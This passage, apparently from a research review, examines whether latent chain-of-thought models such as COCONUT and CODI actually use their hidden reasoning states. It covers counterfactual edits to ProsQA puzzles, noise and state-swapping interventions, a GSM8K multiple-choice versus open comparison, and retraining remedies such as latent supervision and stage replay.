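The edit would not work on every link. If it changed "Every terpus is a brimpus" to "Every terpus is a scrompus", Tom would become a scrompus but would still be a lempus, because every terpus is a gerpus and every gerpus is a brimpus. The question would then have two correct answers.

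Jin and colleagues therefore used breadth-first search to check every edit. Their program first redirects the last link of the correct chain to the other candidate. It accepts the edit only if the search then reaches that candidate and not the original answer. If the edit fails this check, the program looks for another link whose removal would make the original answer unreachable and tries redirecting that one.

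Of the 500 test puzzles, 335 qualified with an edit to the last link and another 70 with an edit to a different link, giving 405 pairs of original and edited questions. In the remaining 95, every link on the way to the answer has a bypass, so no single edit can change the answer cleanly. The selection depends only on the graphs, not on any model's answers, but it favours longer chains. All 12 puzzles with six steps qualified, compared with 135 of the 202 with three steps.

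### Responsiveness falls while accuracy rises

For these pairs, counterfactual responsiveness is the fraction of correctly answered originals for which the model also gives the new correct answer after the edit. At epoch 15, COCONUT answered about 322 of the 405 originals correctly and gave the new correct answer in 220 of those pairs, so its responsiveness was 0.68. At epoch 48, the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, it answered about 391 originals correctly but gave the new correct answer in only 65 of those pairs, so its responsiveness was 0.17. The table gives the counts for eight checkpoints. The numbers of correct originals and "neither" answers are estimates calculated from the published accuracies.

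| Epoch | Originals correct | Followed the edit | Kept the old answer | Gave neither candidate | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 218 | 172 | 16 | 30 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 275 | 198 | 42 | 35 | 0.72 |
| 15 | 322 | 220 | 41 | 61 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 339 | 128 | 157 | 54 | 0.38 |
| 17 | 357 | 75 | 259 | 23 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 367 | 104 | 240 | 23 | 0.28 |
| 30 | 392 | 78 | 312 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 48 | 391 | 65 | 326 | 0 | 0.17 |

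Up to epoch 15, the ratio falls slightly even though the model is improving at the task, as shown by the rise in pairs with both answers correct from 172 to 220. Then, in a single epoch, 92 of those pairs stop having both answers correct, while accuracy on the originals rises.

Over epochs 11 to 20, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6% and responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. Accuracy on all edited questions, whether or not the model had answered the originals correctly, also fell, from 60.7% to 27.9%. The fall in responsiveness is therefore not a side effect of dividing by a growing number of correct originals.

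The type of failure also changed. When the model failed to follow an edit at epoch 15, it named a category that was neither candidate more often than it repeated its old answer. By epoch 48, it repeated its old answer every time it failed. A model guessing between the two candidates would follow about half of the edits, so a score of 0.17 means that the model systematically repeats its old answer after the edit has made that answer wrong.

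The largest drop in responsiveness at any of the six stage changes was 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.37), between epochs 15 and 16, when the third hidden state replaced a written step. Optimiser restarts alone do not explain this drop. The COCONUT training program restarts its optimiser, the component that calculates the weight adjustments, at every epoch, but responsiveness rose by 0.004 on average across the 43 epoch boundaries without a stage change. The biggest drop among those boundaries came between epochs 16 and 17, immediately after the third state was added. A run with a delayed stage change tests the effect of the schedule more directly.

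The model's responsiveness before stage 3 may have come largely from the steps it was still writing. Most of the edits change the last link of the chain. In stage 2, a model working on Tom's puzzle still has to write that link, "Every brimpus is a …", so it can copy the new ending from the edited question. In stage 3, the model no longer writes that sentence, which might explain why this stage matters so much. Consistent with this, responsiveness in stage 3 fell most for three-step puzzles, which had just lost their last written step, and less for longer ones.

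Jin and colleagues repeated the COCONUT run up to epoch 25 with two more random seeds. In all three runs, average responsiveness fell from 0.65–0.68 in stage 2 to 0.26–0.31 in stage 3 and 0.13–0.15 in stage 4, while average accuracy rose from about 77% to 88% and then 93%. Between epochs 15 and 16, responsiveness fell more in the new runs than in the original, by 0.45 and 0.39.

They also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model about ten times as large, on a shorter schedule. Its responsiveness under COCONUT fell by 42.3 percentage points during stages 2 and 3 (95% confidence interval 36.7 to 47.9) while its accuracy rose. Responsiveness continued to fall as more hidden states replaced written steps.

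### CODI and the two baselines

CODI showed no such loss because it was barely responsive to begin with. With GPT-2, it followed none of the edits after the first epoch and at most 0.65% up to epoch 18. At epoch 37, its best checkpoint by validation accuracy, it followed 3.8%. The Llama version also remained weakly responsive as its accuracy improved.

These numbers can be compared with two GPT-2 baselines, one that writes out all its steps and one that answers immediately. Each row uses the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy.

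| Training | Accuracy on originals | Both answers correct | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCONUT | 96.5% | 16.0% | 0.166 |
| Immediate answer | 80.2% | 0.2% | 0.003 |
| Written steps | 75.6% | 54.8% | 0.725 |

The model with written steps is the least accurate of the three on the original questions, but the most accurate by a wide margin when both versions of a question have to be right. Its responsiveness also stayed around 0.7 for chains of every length throughout training, unlike COCONUT's.

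The immediate-answer model gets four out of five original problems right, but when an edit changes the correct answer, it almost never gives the new one. It must have learned a way to do well on ProsQA that requires no intermediate reasoning and depends very little on the sentence that determines the answer. CODI is about as responsive to edits as this baseline, which suggests that it learned something similar.

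Jin and colleagues suggest that both latent methods may be less responsive than written reasoning because their training supervises the intermediate steps more weakly. This is plausible, but comparing COCONUT with CODI cannot establish it. The two runs used different learning rates and numbers of epochs, and CODI trained only small added components and kept GPT-2's weights frozen. CODI was run with only one seed. The change within the COCONUT runs is much better supported than any explanation of the difference between the methods.

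### Replacing the hidden states

High counterfactual responsiveness would not show that the hidden states contributed to the answer, because a model could solve both versions of Tom's puzzle while reading the question, without using those states.

To test the contribution of the states, Jin and colleagues left the question alone and replaced all the hidden states in one of three ways. They used vectors of zeros, the average state at the same position across a sample of questions, or random noise scaled to the length of the original state. The model then continued to its answer. Their main measure was

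output change rate = P(answer with replaced states ≠ answer with the model's own states)

A rate of 0 means the replacement changed no answers. The rate also counts changes from one wrong answer to another, so the researchers separately measured how often correct answers stayed correct.

In COCONUT, both the output change rate and responsiveness ended up very low, but they did not fall together at every point.

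| Epoch | Responsiveness (%) | Answers changed by noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 71 | 13.9 |
| 10 | 72 | 10.1 |
| 15 | 68 | 6.5 |
| 16 | 38 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 28 | 3.8 |
| 48 | 17 | 0.0 |

Between epochs 6 and 15, the effect of noise halved while responsiveness hardly changed. Responsiveness then collapsed within one epoch, while the effect of noise stayed almost the same. The two additional seeds also show no consistent change in the effect of noise at that point, with a rise from 6.4% to 7.0% in one and a fall from 5.9% to 4.9% in the other. Jin and colleagues describe the fall in output change rate as the counterpart of the fall in responsiveness. That description is fair for training as a whole, but it does not explain the sudden loss of responsiveness.

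The growing number of hidden states does not explain why noise has less effect over training. If anything, replacing six states should do more damage than replacing one. When the researchers replaced only the first state throughout, noise changed 3.95% of answers to original questions at epoch 15 and none at epoch 48.

They also gave the model the hidden states from the other question in a pair. If the states carried the answer, those from the edited version of Tom's puzzle should have pushed the model towards scrompus even when it was reading the original. Swapping only the first two states changed just 2 of 2,430 answers, and so did swapping all of them. The tests included epoch 15, when the model was still following most edits, so even then its responsiveness did not seem to depend on information that only the hidden states carried. The tests don't rule out that the states contained information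 about the answer, because the model could still read its own question.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, found the same lack of dependence in finished models. When they ended the hidden reasoning early, COCONUT and CODI rarely needed any of their hidden states on ProsQA. They then trained models that could answer immediately, write their steps or use hidden states, so that all three modes shared the same training data. Hidden states gave COCONUT no advantage over an immediate answer, and the difference in CODI was at most 0.4 percentage points. The higher accuracy of latent models on ProsQA therefore probably comes from their training rather than from extra computation when they answer, as Hao and colleagues' pause-token result had suggested.

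Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found that a COCONUT version of GPT-2 was 99.0% accurate both with and without its hidden states. When they translated the states into probabilities over categories, the final answer already dominated at the first position, whereas a step-by-step search should first favour the next category in the chain. This is strong evidence against the breadth-first search that Hao and colleagues proposed, at least as something the model needs to do in its hidden states.

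Hidden states can still matter on this kind of problem. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on a simplified version of ProsQA, without the general language training GPT-2 had received. A two-layer model scored 94.5% with its hidden states and 13.8% without them. Cui and colleagues tested CoLaR, a latent method that trains each hidden state to match an average of the written tokens it replaces. Strong noise reduced the accuracy of its Llama version from 98.2% to 60.9%, while the Llama version of COCONUT stayed at 99.4%. Whether a latent model uses its hidden states therefore depends on how it was trained as well as on the task. Jin and colleagues' GSM8K models support this, since the effect of noise rose during training when the problems were open questions.

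### When the replacement decides the result

For the Llama version of CODI, the result depended heavily on what replaced the hidden states. At the final checkpoint, replacing them with average states changed 0.39% of the answers and noise changed 1.40%, but zeros changed 36.91%. A researcher who tried only zeros would conclude that the model relies substantially on its hidden states, and one who tried only noise that it hardly uses them.

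Replacing a hidden state with random noise removes its content, as zeros do, but keeps its usual length. If the answers had depended on that content, noise should have changed many of them too. Zeros therefore probably changed the answers because they are unlike the inputs the model receives in normal use. Jin and colleagues make only the safer claim that the output change rate depends on the scale and content of the replacement.

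Too much noise can cause a similar problem. When Cui and colleagues added noise roughly a hundred times as long as the average GPT-2 hidden state, their COCONUT model's accuracy fell from 97.8% to 89.0%. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, noise of normal length changed no answers at the end of training. The models came from different training runs, but the extreme noise may explain some of the drop in accuracy.

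In the Llama version of COCONUT, noise changed 4.75% of answers at the first checkpoint with hidden states and none at the last. Over ten checkpoints, the output change rate and responsiveness had a correlation of 0.89. But any two measures that decline over training will correlate, and in the GPT-2 results, the two fell at different times.

### The same questions before and after the loss

Jin and colleagues tracked three groups of pairs in the GPT-2 COCONUT run to see whether the hidden states lost influence on the same questions where the model stopped following the edit. Averages over all questions cannot show this. In the stable group (41 pairs), the model followed the edit at epochs 15 and 48. In the drift group (68 pairs), it followed the edit at epoch 15 but kept its old answer at epochs 16 and 48. In the retention group (37 pairs), it kept its old answer at epochs 15 and 48.

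Noise can make the model less certain of its answer without changing the answer, so the researchers used a finer measure than the output change rate. They took the logarithm of the model's probability for its chosen candidate, subtracted the logarithm for the other candidate, and recorded how much noise reduced this margin. A reduction of 1.71 means noise cut the odds in favour of the chosen candidate by a factor of about 5.5. The table shows the median reduction.

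| Group and question | Epoch 15 | Epoch 16 | Epoch 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, edited question | 1.93 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| Drift, edited question | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Drift, original question | 1.87 | 2.38 | 0.20 |
| Retention, edited question | 2.31 | 3.37 | 0.25 |

On edited questions in the drift group, the effect of noise fell by about two thirds in the same epoch that the model stopped following the edit. This may be the link that the output change rate missed, but the effect also halved in the stable group, where the model was still following the edit at epoch 48, so the fall is not specific to questions on which responsiveness disappeared. The drift group's values before and after the fall also describe the effect of noise on different answers, because the model chose the new answer at epoch 15 and the old one at epoch 16.

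By epoch 48, noise had little effect in any group. The cohort analysis therefore confirms that the hidden states lost influence in every group, but it does not show that this loss caused the model to stop following edits.

### Edits that leave the answer unchanged

A sceptic could argue that the late COCONUT models fail on edited questions for reasons unrelated to how they reason. Editing a statement might produce an unusual puzzle, and a model that has adapted closely to its training data might do badly on puzzles unlike those it was trained on.

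Jin and colleagues addressed this with a second kind of edit. For 345 of the 405 pairs, they found a statement they could change without changing the correct answer, which they again confirmed with breadth-first search. They then compared the two kinds of edit on those 345 puzzles.

| Edit | Accuracy at epoch 15 | Epoch 16 | Epoch 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the answer unchanged | 79.42% | 86.67% | 96.81% |
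| Changes the answer | 62.61% | 43.19% | 20.87% |

At epoch 48, the model was about as accurate after an edit that did not change the correct answer as it was on the original questions. This rules out the simplest form of the objection, that a rewritten statement by itself confuses the model.

The control does not rule out a narrower version of the objection. As Jin and colleagues acknowledge, the model might have particular difficulty with the kind of puzzle that an answer-changing edit produces. High accuracy when the answer stays the same does not show that the model read the new statement and reasoned correctly from it, because a model that ignores every edit would also be right on those questions. Jin and colleagues point out that Hao and colleagues' generator could have produced each edited graph if its nodes came in a different order, but they accept that the change may still affect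 how well a model generalises.

The way the generator chooses the two candidates suggests one such difficulty. It builds each graph outwards from two starting nodes. The correct candidate descends only from the first, which stands for the person in the question, and the wrong candidate only from the second. After the edit to Tom's puzzle, scrompus descends from both, and no statement mentions lempus. A model could answer every original question correctly by rejecting the candidate that descends from the second node. It would still reject scrompus after the edit, when scrompus is the right answer.

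This shortcut would explain how a model can be almost perfect on the original puzzles and still repeat its old answer after an edit, but none of these experiments shows that the models use it. Training on puzzles in which the correct candidate sometimes belongs to both families would make the shortcut unreliable. If responsiveness then survived the later stages, that would suggest that the original puzzles, as well as the training method, had contributed to its loss.

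## The same math problems as multiple choice and as open questions

Every ProsQA puzzle names its two possible answers, so the decline in COCONUT's use of its hidden states might occur only with two-choice questions. To test this, Jin and colleagues trained GPT-2 with COCONUT on two versions of the GSM8K word problems: a choice version, in which the model picks one of two answers, and an open version, in which it has to produce the number itself.

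In one of the problems, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku, and the question is how long she took to solve 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In the open version, the model must produce 70. In the choice version, the problem might end with "A) 70" and "B) 40", and the model answers with a letter.

Jin and colleagues took each wrong option from a published multiple-choice edition of GSM8K if one was available. Otherwise they used an intermediate value from the worked solution, such as Carmen's 30 or 40. As a last resort, they changed the correct answer by 1 or 10, doubled it or halved it. The correct answer was option A half of the time, so a model could gain nothing by preferring one letter.

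Both versions had 385,620 training problems, and the two runs used the same settings. For each version, the researchers first trained a model that writes its steps, then started COCONUT from that model's best checkpoint. Two hidden states replaced each written step that the schedule removed. The model therefore had two hidden states at the first COCONUT checkpoint (epoch 4) and six from epoch 10 until training ended at epoch 25.

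### Opposite trends

Jin and colleagues replaced all the hidden states with noise of normal length and measured the output change rate, the share of answers that changed. In a second test, they replaced the hidden states with those the model had produced for a different problem.

| Version | Replacement | Answers changed, epoch 4 | Answers changed, epoch 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Noise | 31.6% | 10.1% |
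| Choice | States from another problem | 33.3% | 11.3% |
| Open | Noise | 64.1% | 87.4% |
| Open | States from another problem | 88.7% | 93.2% |

The effect of noise has a different ceiling in each version. A model that picked a letter at random after the replacement would still repeat its earlier choice about half of the time, whereas a random number would almost never match the earlier one. The trends are therefore more informative than the absolute rates. During training, the effect of noise fell by two thirds in the choice version, much as it had on ProsQA, but rose in the open version. Some rise would be expected in both, because they followed the same training schedule, which moves more of the reasoning out of the text and into the hidden states.

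The open model gets most problems wrong, so many of these changes could be from one wrong number to another. Cui and colleagues measured accuracy instead, using much stronger noise. Their GPT-2 COCONUT model's accuracy on open GSM8K problems fell from 34.1% to 3.8%, so the correct answers evidently depended on the hidden states too.

On the validation problems, COCONUT was more accurate than written reasoning in the multiple-choice version (86.8% against 82.8%) but less accurate in the open version (35.6% against 44.6%). Its hidden states had lost influence only in the multiple-choice version.

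### Wrong answers that zeros corrected

When Jin and colleagues replaced the hidden states with zeros at the last checkpoint of the multiple-choice version, 18.0% of the wrong answers became right. They conclude that the model's own states can interfere with a correct answer.

That is true of those answers, but with only two options, any wrong answer that changes becomes right. Replacing the states with zeros also turned 8.1% of the correct answers into wrong ones. At the validation accuracy of 86.8%, it would spoil about 70 answers in every 1,000 and correct about 24, so removing the states would still lower accuracy overall.

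The corrections also became rarer during training. Zeros corrected 51.0% of the wrong answers at epoch 4, 28.0% at epoch 13 and 18.0% at epoch 25. We would expect a rate of about half if the model were guessing on those problems and the zeros made it guess again. At the last checkpoint, noise corrected 16.2% and average states 15.5%, so the effect doesn't seem specific to zeros. The model probably had only a slight preference for its wrong answers, so almost any disturbance could change them.

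### What the two options may have changed

The trends may be opposite because having two options allows shortcuts. A model choosing between 70 and 40 does not have to calculate Carmen's total. The sudokus alone take 40 minutes, so 40 must be too low, and a model could learn to recognise such values without adding anything up.

The accuracies give this some support. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, an accuracy of 86.8% with two options implies that it knows about 74% of the answers. The open-question COCONUT model produced the right number for only 36%. For the models with written steps, the same calculation gives 66%, compared with 45% correct on open questions. The options therefore seem to help both kinds of model, especially the latent one. This calculation is crude because it treats every answer as either known or guessed, and ruling out an implausible option is also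 a legitimate way to solve a problem.

Jin and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to the answer format. The two models learned from different text, since only one set of problems contained distractors. They also started from different weights, because each began as a written-step model trained on its own version of the problems. The multiple-choice model may have learned ways of answering that made hidden states unnecessary before COCONUT training began. Each version was also run only once. Starting both runs from the same checkpoint and varying the number of options would be a better test of the format.

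Even if the format is responsible, the multiple-choice model could be calculating the answer directly from the question instead of taking a shortcut. Changing the numbers in the problems would help distinguish these two possibilities, but the researchers tested edited questions only on ProsQA.

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) deliberately planted a shortcut in MMLU exam questions by making option C correct about 75% of the time, then trained Llama 3 8B on them with COCONUT. On a balanced test, about 70% of this model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% for a model trained on balanced data. The multiple-choice version of GSM8K avoids this particular shortcut because A and B are correct equally often.

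A second experiment used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and added passages that hinted at the correct answer without stating it. A model trained with these passages scored nearly 100% when a passage favoured the right answer, nearly 0% when it favoured a wrong one, and 13% without a passage. A model trained without them scored slightly above 60% in all three cases.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that latent reasoning encourages such shortcuts. Errors in the direction of the passage rose from 20% after the first epoch, when the model still wrote all its steps, to nearly 100% after the second, which introduced hidden states. But the second epoch also gave the model more practice with the passages. The experiment had no written-step model trained on the same passages for as long, so it shows that COCONUT models learn shortcuts, as most models do, but not whether hidden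 states make the problem worse.

### Larger models and other subjects

The same researchers also swapped intermediate reasoning between questions, as in the second GSM8K test, but in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on ProntoQA, a simpler dataset related to ProsQA, and tested it on MMLU, once with written steps and once with five hidden states.

| Model | Written steps: accuracy before and after | Answers changed | Hidden states: accuracy before and after | Answers changed |
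|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8%, 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9%, 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2%, 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7%, 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2%, 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3%, 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5%, 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4%, 71.0% | 23.1% |

Replacing a question's hidden states with those of another question did little damage, and Zhang and colleagues describe the hidden states as placeholders. That description fits these models on these questions, but the models had learned to use hidden states on logic puzzles and may never have learned to store anything useful about an exam question in them. Text borrowed from another question is also a harsher intervention, because it may state an answer outright. The identical 75.2% for Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 may be a copying error, since the two models' results with hidden states are far apart.

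The subject of the questions affects how much a model's answers depend on its intermediate reasoning, even when training and testing match. Li, Bai and colleagues (*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, 2026) trained COCONUT and CODI models from GPT-2, Llama 1B and Qwen3 4B on open GSM8K problems and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They then replaced one of the six hidden states at a time with zeros and let the model recompute everything that followed. This changed 10–20% of answers or more in several models on GSM8K, but mostly fewer than 10% on CommonsenseQA.

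They also stopped the hidden reasoning early. On CommonsenseQA, a model needed only the first few states to answer nearly all the questions it would ever get right. On GSM8K, the number of questions it could answer often kept growing up to the sixth state.

These results agree with the GSM8K comparison, but here the subject changes along with the format, and commonsense questions may need fewer steps. Zeros can also disturb a model just because they are unusual inputs, as they did with the Llama version of CODI on ProsQA, so the higher rates on GSM8K may overstate how much the answers depend on the states' contents. The low rates on CommonsenseQA are harder to explain away, although removing one state at a time would miss information that several states share.

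### Stronger training signals

Cui and colleagues looked for an explanation in how training supervises the hidden states. They class COCONUT and CODI as weakly supervised because neither method gives every hidden state its own target. They class CoLaR and SIM-CoT as strongly supervised. CoLaR's hidden states must match averaged written tokens. In SIM-CoT, which they ran as an extension of CODI, a decoder must reconstruct the corresponding written step from each hidden state. The table gives the methods' accuracies on open GSM8K problems before and after very strong noise.

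| Method | Llama 1B, before | Llama 1B, after | GPT-2, before | GPT-2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCONUT | 37.0% | 20.6% | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| CODI | 55.6% | 27.5% | 43.6% | 8.9% |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0% | 10.1% | 42.2% | 7.1% |
| CoLaR | 25.2% | 3.3% | 18.4% | 2.8% |
| Written steps | 61.7% | 0.03% | 43.6% | 0.08% |

In Llama, the two weakly supervised methods kept about half of their accuracy, and the two strongly supervised ones kept less than a fifth. This is the pattern Cui and colleagues expected. GPT-2 did not show it, and COCONUT lost a larger share of its accuracy there than any other latent method. SIM-CoT on Llama was also an exception on ProsQA, still scoring 97.6% under noise. Supervision probably matters, but it does not determine the result alone. CoLaR showed the most consistent dependence and was also the least accurate method on GSM8K.

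In a related experiment, Cui and colleagues made two changes to COCONUT's training on ProsQA. They mixed examples from earlier stages into later ones, and in the early stages they trained the model to predict only the next step after its hidden states, so that it saw the final answer less often. With either change alone, accuracy under noise stayed above 93%. With both changes, accuracy fell from 93.6% without noise to 4.4% with noise.

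The retrained model's answers clearly depend on what occupies the hidden-state positions. But each ProsQA question has two candidate answers, so a model that had only lost its reasoning could still guess right about half the time. An accuracy of 4.4% suggests that the noise stopped the model from naming either candidate. The written-step models have the same problem, scoring 0.4% and 0% on ProsQA under noise. Noise of normal length would better show whether the model had lost its reasoning or its ability to answer at all.

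### Intermediate results in the hidden states

Hidden states therefore usually affect the answer on open arithmetic questions. To find out what the states contain, Dilgren and Wiegreffe translated each one into the words it makes most probable. For Carmen's problem, a GPT-2 COCONUT model had 30 as the top word at one position, 40 at a later one and 70 after that.

A program then searched for complete solutions among the ten most probable words at each position. It found one for 93% of the problems that this model answered correctly, when it could also use numbers from the question. For the other three models (COCONUT on Llama, and CODI on both), it found one for 65–71%. When the program searched for solutions to unrelated problems with the same number of steps, the best of five attempts succeeded only 2–8% of the time, so chance matches alone don't explain the higher rates.

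Dilgren and Wiegreffe also edited the questions. If a state seems to contain 10 × 3 = 30, changing the 3 in the question to a 4 should change the state's top number to 40. They made three such edits for every step. In the GPT-2 COCONUT model, they could assemble a full solution for 67% of the correctly answered problems when all three edits had to succeed, and for 93% when one success was enough. The states therefore change with the question, at least in this model. In its Llama counterpart, the share of verified solutions was up to 49 percentage points lower.

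None of this proves that the model uses the numbers it stores, as the researchers acknowledge. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) argues that a pattern in hidden states needs controls and causal tests before it is interpreted as a mechanism. Dilgren and Wiegreffe compared hidden states, written steps and immediate answers in the same models, and their results give a reason for caution. On the arithmetic problems, COCONUT's hidden states scored within one percentage point of immediate answers. CODI's scored 5.9 points higher than immediate answers with GPT-2 and 2.4 points lower with Llama. Written steps beat hidden states in all four cases, by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

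Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, provide the missing causal test on a simpler task. They trained a three-layer CODI model to process a list of numbers one at a time. The running value s starts as the first number, and each further number x updates it by the rule

new s = s · x + 1 (mod 50)

For the list 6, 9, 4, the first update gives 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which wraps around to 5, and the second gives 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. The model gets the three numbers, passes through six hidden states and has to answer 21. If it works step by step, the 5 should appear somewhere in those states.

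The researchers could decode the intermediate value at all six hidden states, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. When they blocked the answer position from reading the hidden states and the markers on either side of them, accuracy fell to 3.8%. Reopening just one of the first four states restored most of the accuracy. The model read the last number, 4 in this example, directly from the question when it answered.

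To find where the model does the calculation, Liang and Pan gave it a wrong second number and copied in activity from the correct run at one position at a time. Copying it at the marker before the first hidden state restored every answer. Copying it at the first hidden state restored about 80%, at the second about 70%, and at the later ones none. The model had apparently worked out the 5 by the time it finished reading the question. In this case, the model does use the hidden states to carry an intermediate result to the answer, but it does not seem to calculate that result there.

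With three updates, both intermediate values appeared in the hidden states, but with four to 31 updates, only the last one or two did. Liang and Pan explain this by the choice of 50, which lets many updates discard information. If x is 25, for example, the new value is 1 when s was even and 26 when it was odd, and nothing else about the earlier numbers matters. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and lose information like this, so a model can often do well by tracking the early numbers roughly and the last few closely.

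When the modulus is a prime such as 41, no update loses information. With such a modulus, accuracy dropped sharply, and the researchers could no longer decode even the last intermediate value from the hidden states. The same contrast appeared in a second task, where they directly set how many updates lose information. The number of steps in a problem is therefore a poor guide to how many a latent model carries out.

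In the 31-update task, the pattern remained when the researchers stopped matching the student's hidden states to the teacher's, but disappeared when they also stopped training the teacher on written steps. This fits Cui and colleagues' view that supervising the steps matters, even when the supervision affects the hidden states only indirectly.

### Graph search in theory

The strongest claims for latent reasoning come from mathematics. In two papers from 2025 that Cui and colleagues summarise, Zhu and colleagues proved that one hidden state in a simplified transformer can encode several searches of a graph at once, and explained how ordinary training can produce such states. In Tom's puzzle, for example, a single state could represent both brimpus and fompus. These results do not show that a GPT-2 model trained on ProsQA learns to search this way.

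Cui and colleagues looked for signs of parallel search in a COCONUT model on GSM8K, after retraining it to switch from hidden states to text partway through. They let it pass through one to five hidden states, then sampled the rest of the solution 100 times. It produced an average of 18.8 different next steps after one hidden state, 20.4 after two and 15.8 after five. When the first steps were text, the averages fell from 3.7 to 1.3. The hidden states left more possibilities open than text did, but the number would have grown with each step if the model had been keeping every branch of a search.

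The extra possibilities did not make the model's most common answer more reliable. After one hidden state, at least one of the 100 solutions was correct for 82.3% of the problems, compared with 62.2% after one written step, but the most common answer was correct for about 44% in both cases. After five steps, the most common answer was correct for 39.4% of the problems with hidden states and 43.6% with text. A vague state could produce this variety as easily as a parallel search. GSM8K is also a weak test of the theory, because a word problem like Carmen's is a short calculation with no graph to explore.

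## Retraining to move and reduce the loss of responsiveness

COCONUT's responsiveness to edited ProsQA puzzles fell at different stages for puzzles of different lengths. A three-step puzzle has no written steps left at stage 3, a four-step puzzle has none left at stage 4, and so on. When Jin and colleagues split their 405 pairs of original and edited puzzles by length, COCONUT lost its responsiveness to each group at the stage that replaced the group's last written step, or one stage earlier.

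This suggests that replacing written steps causes the loss, since training time is the same for puzzles of every length. But longer puzzles may differ in other ways, and only 12 of the pairs have six steps. To test the idea directly, Jin and colleagues changed the training schedule and retrained the model. The new runs all used GPT-2 on ProsQA and started from saved checkpoints of the original run, so each took 5 to 8 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 36 for the original.

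### Delaying the third hidden state

Delaying the stage change separates its effect from that of longer training. One run started from the epoch 15 checkpoint, stayed in stage 2 for six more epochs and moved to stage 3 at epoch 22. Responsiveness should still have fallen at about epoch 16 if the amount of training caused the loss, but at about epoch 22 if the stage change caused it.

The drop in responsiveness came six epochs later. Responsiveness stayed between 0.64 and 0.69 during the added epochs, then fell from 0.65 to 0.44 in the first epoch of stage 3 (95% confidence interval for the drop 0.15 to 0.29). For three-step puzzles, which had just lost their last written step, it fell from 0.63 to 0.25.

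The overall drop of 0.21 was smaller than in the original run (0.31) or the two runs with other random seeds (0.45 and 0.39). The extra practice in stage 2 may have reduced the drop, or the difference may be ordinary variation between runs. One delayed run is not enough to tell which, but it is good evidence about the timing.

The run also helps with a concern about the optimiser, which uses a record of earlier updates to calculate the next one. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, developed the gradual removal of written steps that inspired COCONUT's stages. They restart the optimiser whenever they remove another token, explaining that the sudden change in training loss upsets its estimates. Hao and colleagues adopted restarts at stage changes, but the training program that Jin and colleagues used restarts the optimiser at every epoch.

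The delayed run therefore went through six restarts without a stage change, and responsiveness held steady. It fell by about a third at the seventh restart, which coincided with the move to stage 3. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a restart could still make a stage change more harmful. Keeping the optimiser's record through a stage change would test this.

Postponing a training stage delays the loss of responsiveness but does not prevent it. Skipping the stages is not a solution either, because Hao and colleagues found that COCONUT models trained without them did no better than models trained to answer immediately.

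### A target for each hidden state

When COCONUT replaces a written step with a hidden state, it also removes the training target for that step. Jin and colleagues restored part of that target by training each hidden state to predict the category that the replaced step had reached.

In Tom's puzzle, the first three hidden states now have to predict terpus, brimpus and lempus, in that order. Each has to predict only the first token of its word, because GPT-2 splits the invented names into pieces. This makes some targets ambiguous. In a sample of 3,000 training questions, 17% of the targets shared their first token with another category in the same question.

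The training loss becomes

L = −1/(|T| + m) · [ Σₜ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens) + Σⱼ log p(cⱼ | hⱼ) ]

The first sum covers the text tokens xₜ that remain after the hidden states, and |T| is the number of these tokens. The second sum covers the m replaced steps, where hⱼ is the hidden state that replaces step j and cⱼ is the first token of the category that the step reached. Without the second sum, and with |T| alone in the denominator, this is the ordinary COCONUT loss. Each hidden-state target counts as much as one text token. The method, called latent supervision, does not change how the model answers questions after training.

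Other researchers had already supervised individual hidden states for different reasons. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed *SIM-CoT* after finding that methods such as COCONUT could collapse when they used 8 or 16 hidden states. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also attributes a collapse of latent reasoning to training on outcomes alone, and discusses methods that train hidden states to predict the rest of the written reasoning. Jin and colleagues' target is much smaller, one token per step, and needs no additional decoder.

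### Mixing in earlier stages

The other remedy, stage replay, keeps showing the model some written steps after the schedule has moved on. Each time a training example comes up, it appears in its form from an earlier stage with probability 0.3. The program always picks a stage that leaves the example with at least one written step.

In stage 4, Tom's puzzle normally has four hidden states and no written steps. A replayed version has zero, one or two hidden states, followed by the remaining steps in words. In runs started from epoch 15, all three versions were equally likely. In runs started from epoch 5, each earlier stage was half as likely as the one after it, so the version with two hidden states made up about 57% of replays.

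Hao and colleagues had also mixed stages with a probability of 0.3, in a variant of COCONUT that they built to study its reasoning. They wanted to keep the model from forgetting earlier stages so that they could switch it between hidden states and text. Cui and colleagues found that mixing could also improve accuracy, raising their GPT-2 model from 34.1% to 41.1% on open GSM8K problems.

### Results with and without written steps

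Jin and colleagues tested latent supervision and stage replay starting from epoch 15, just before the largest loss of responsiveness, and from epoch 5, before any hidden state had replaced a reasoning step. A fourth run from epoch 5 combined both remedies. To save time, they limited every later stage to two epochs, and they compared the results with a standard COCONUT run on the same shortened schedule.

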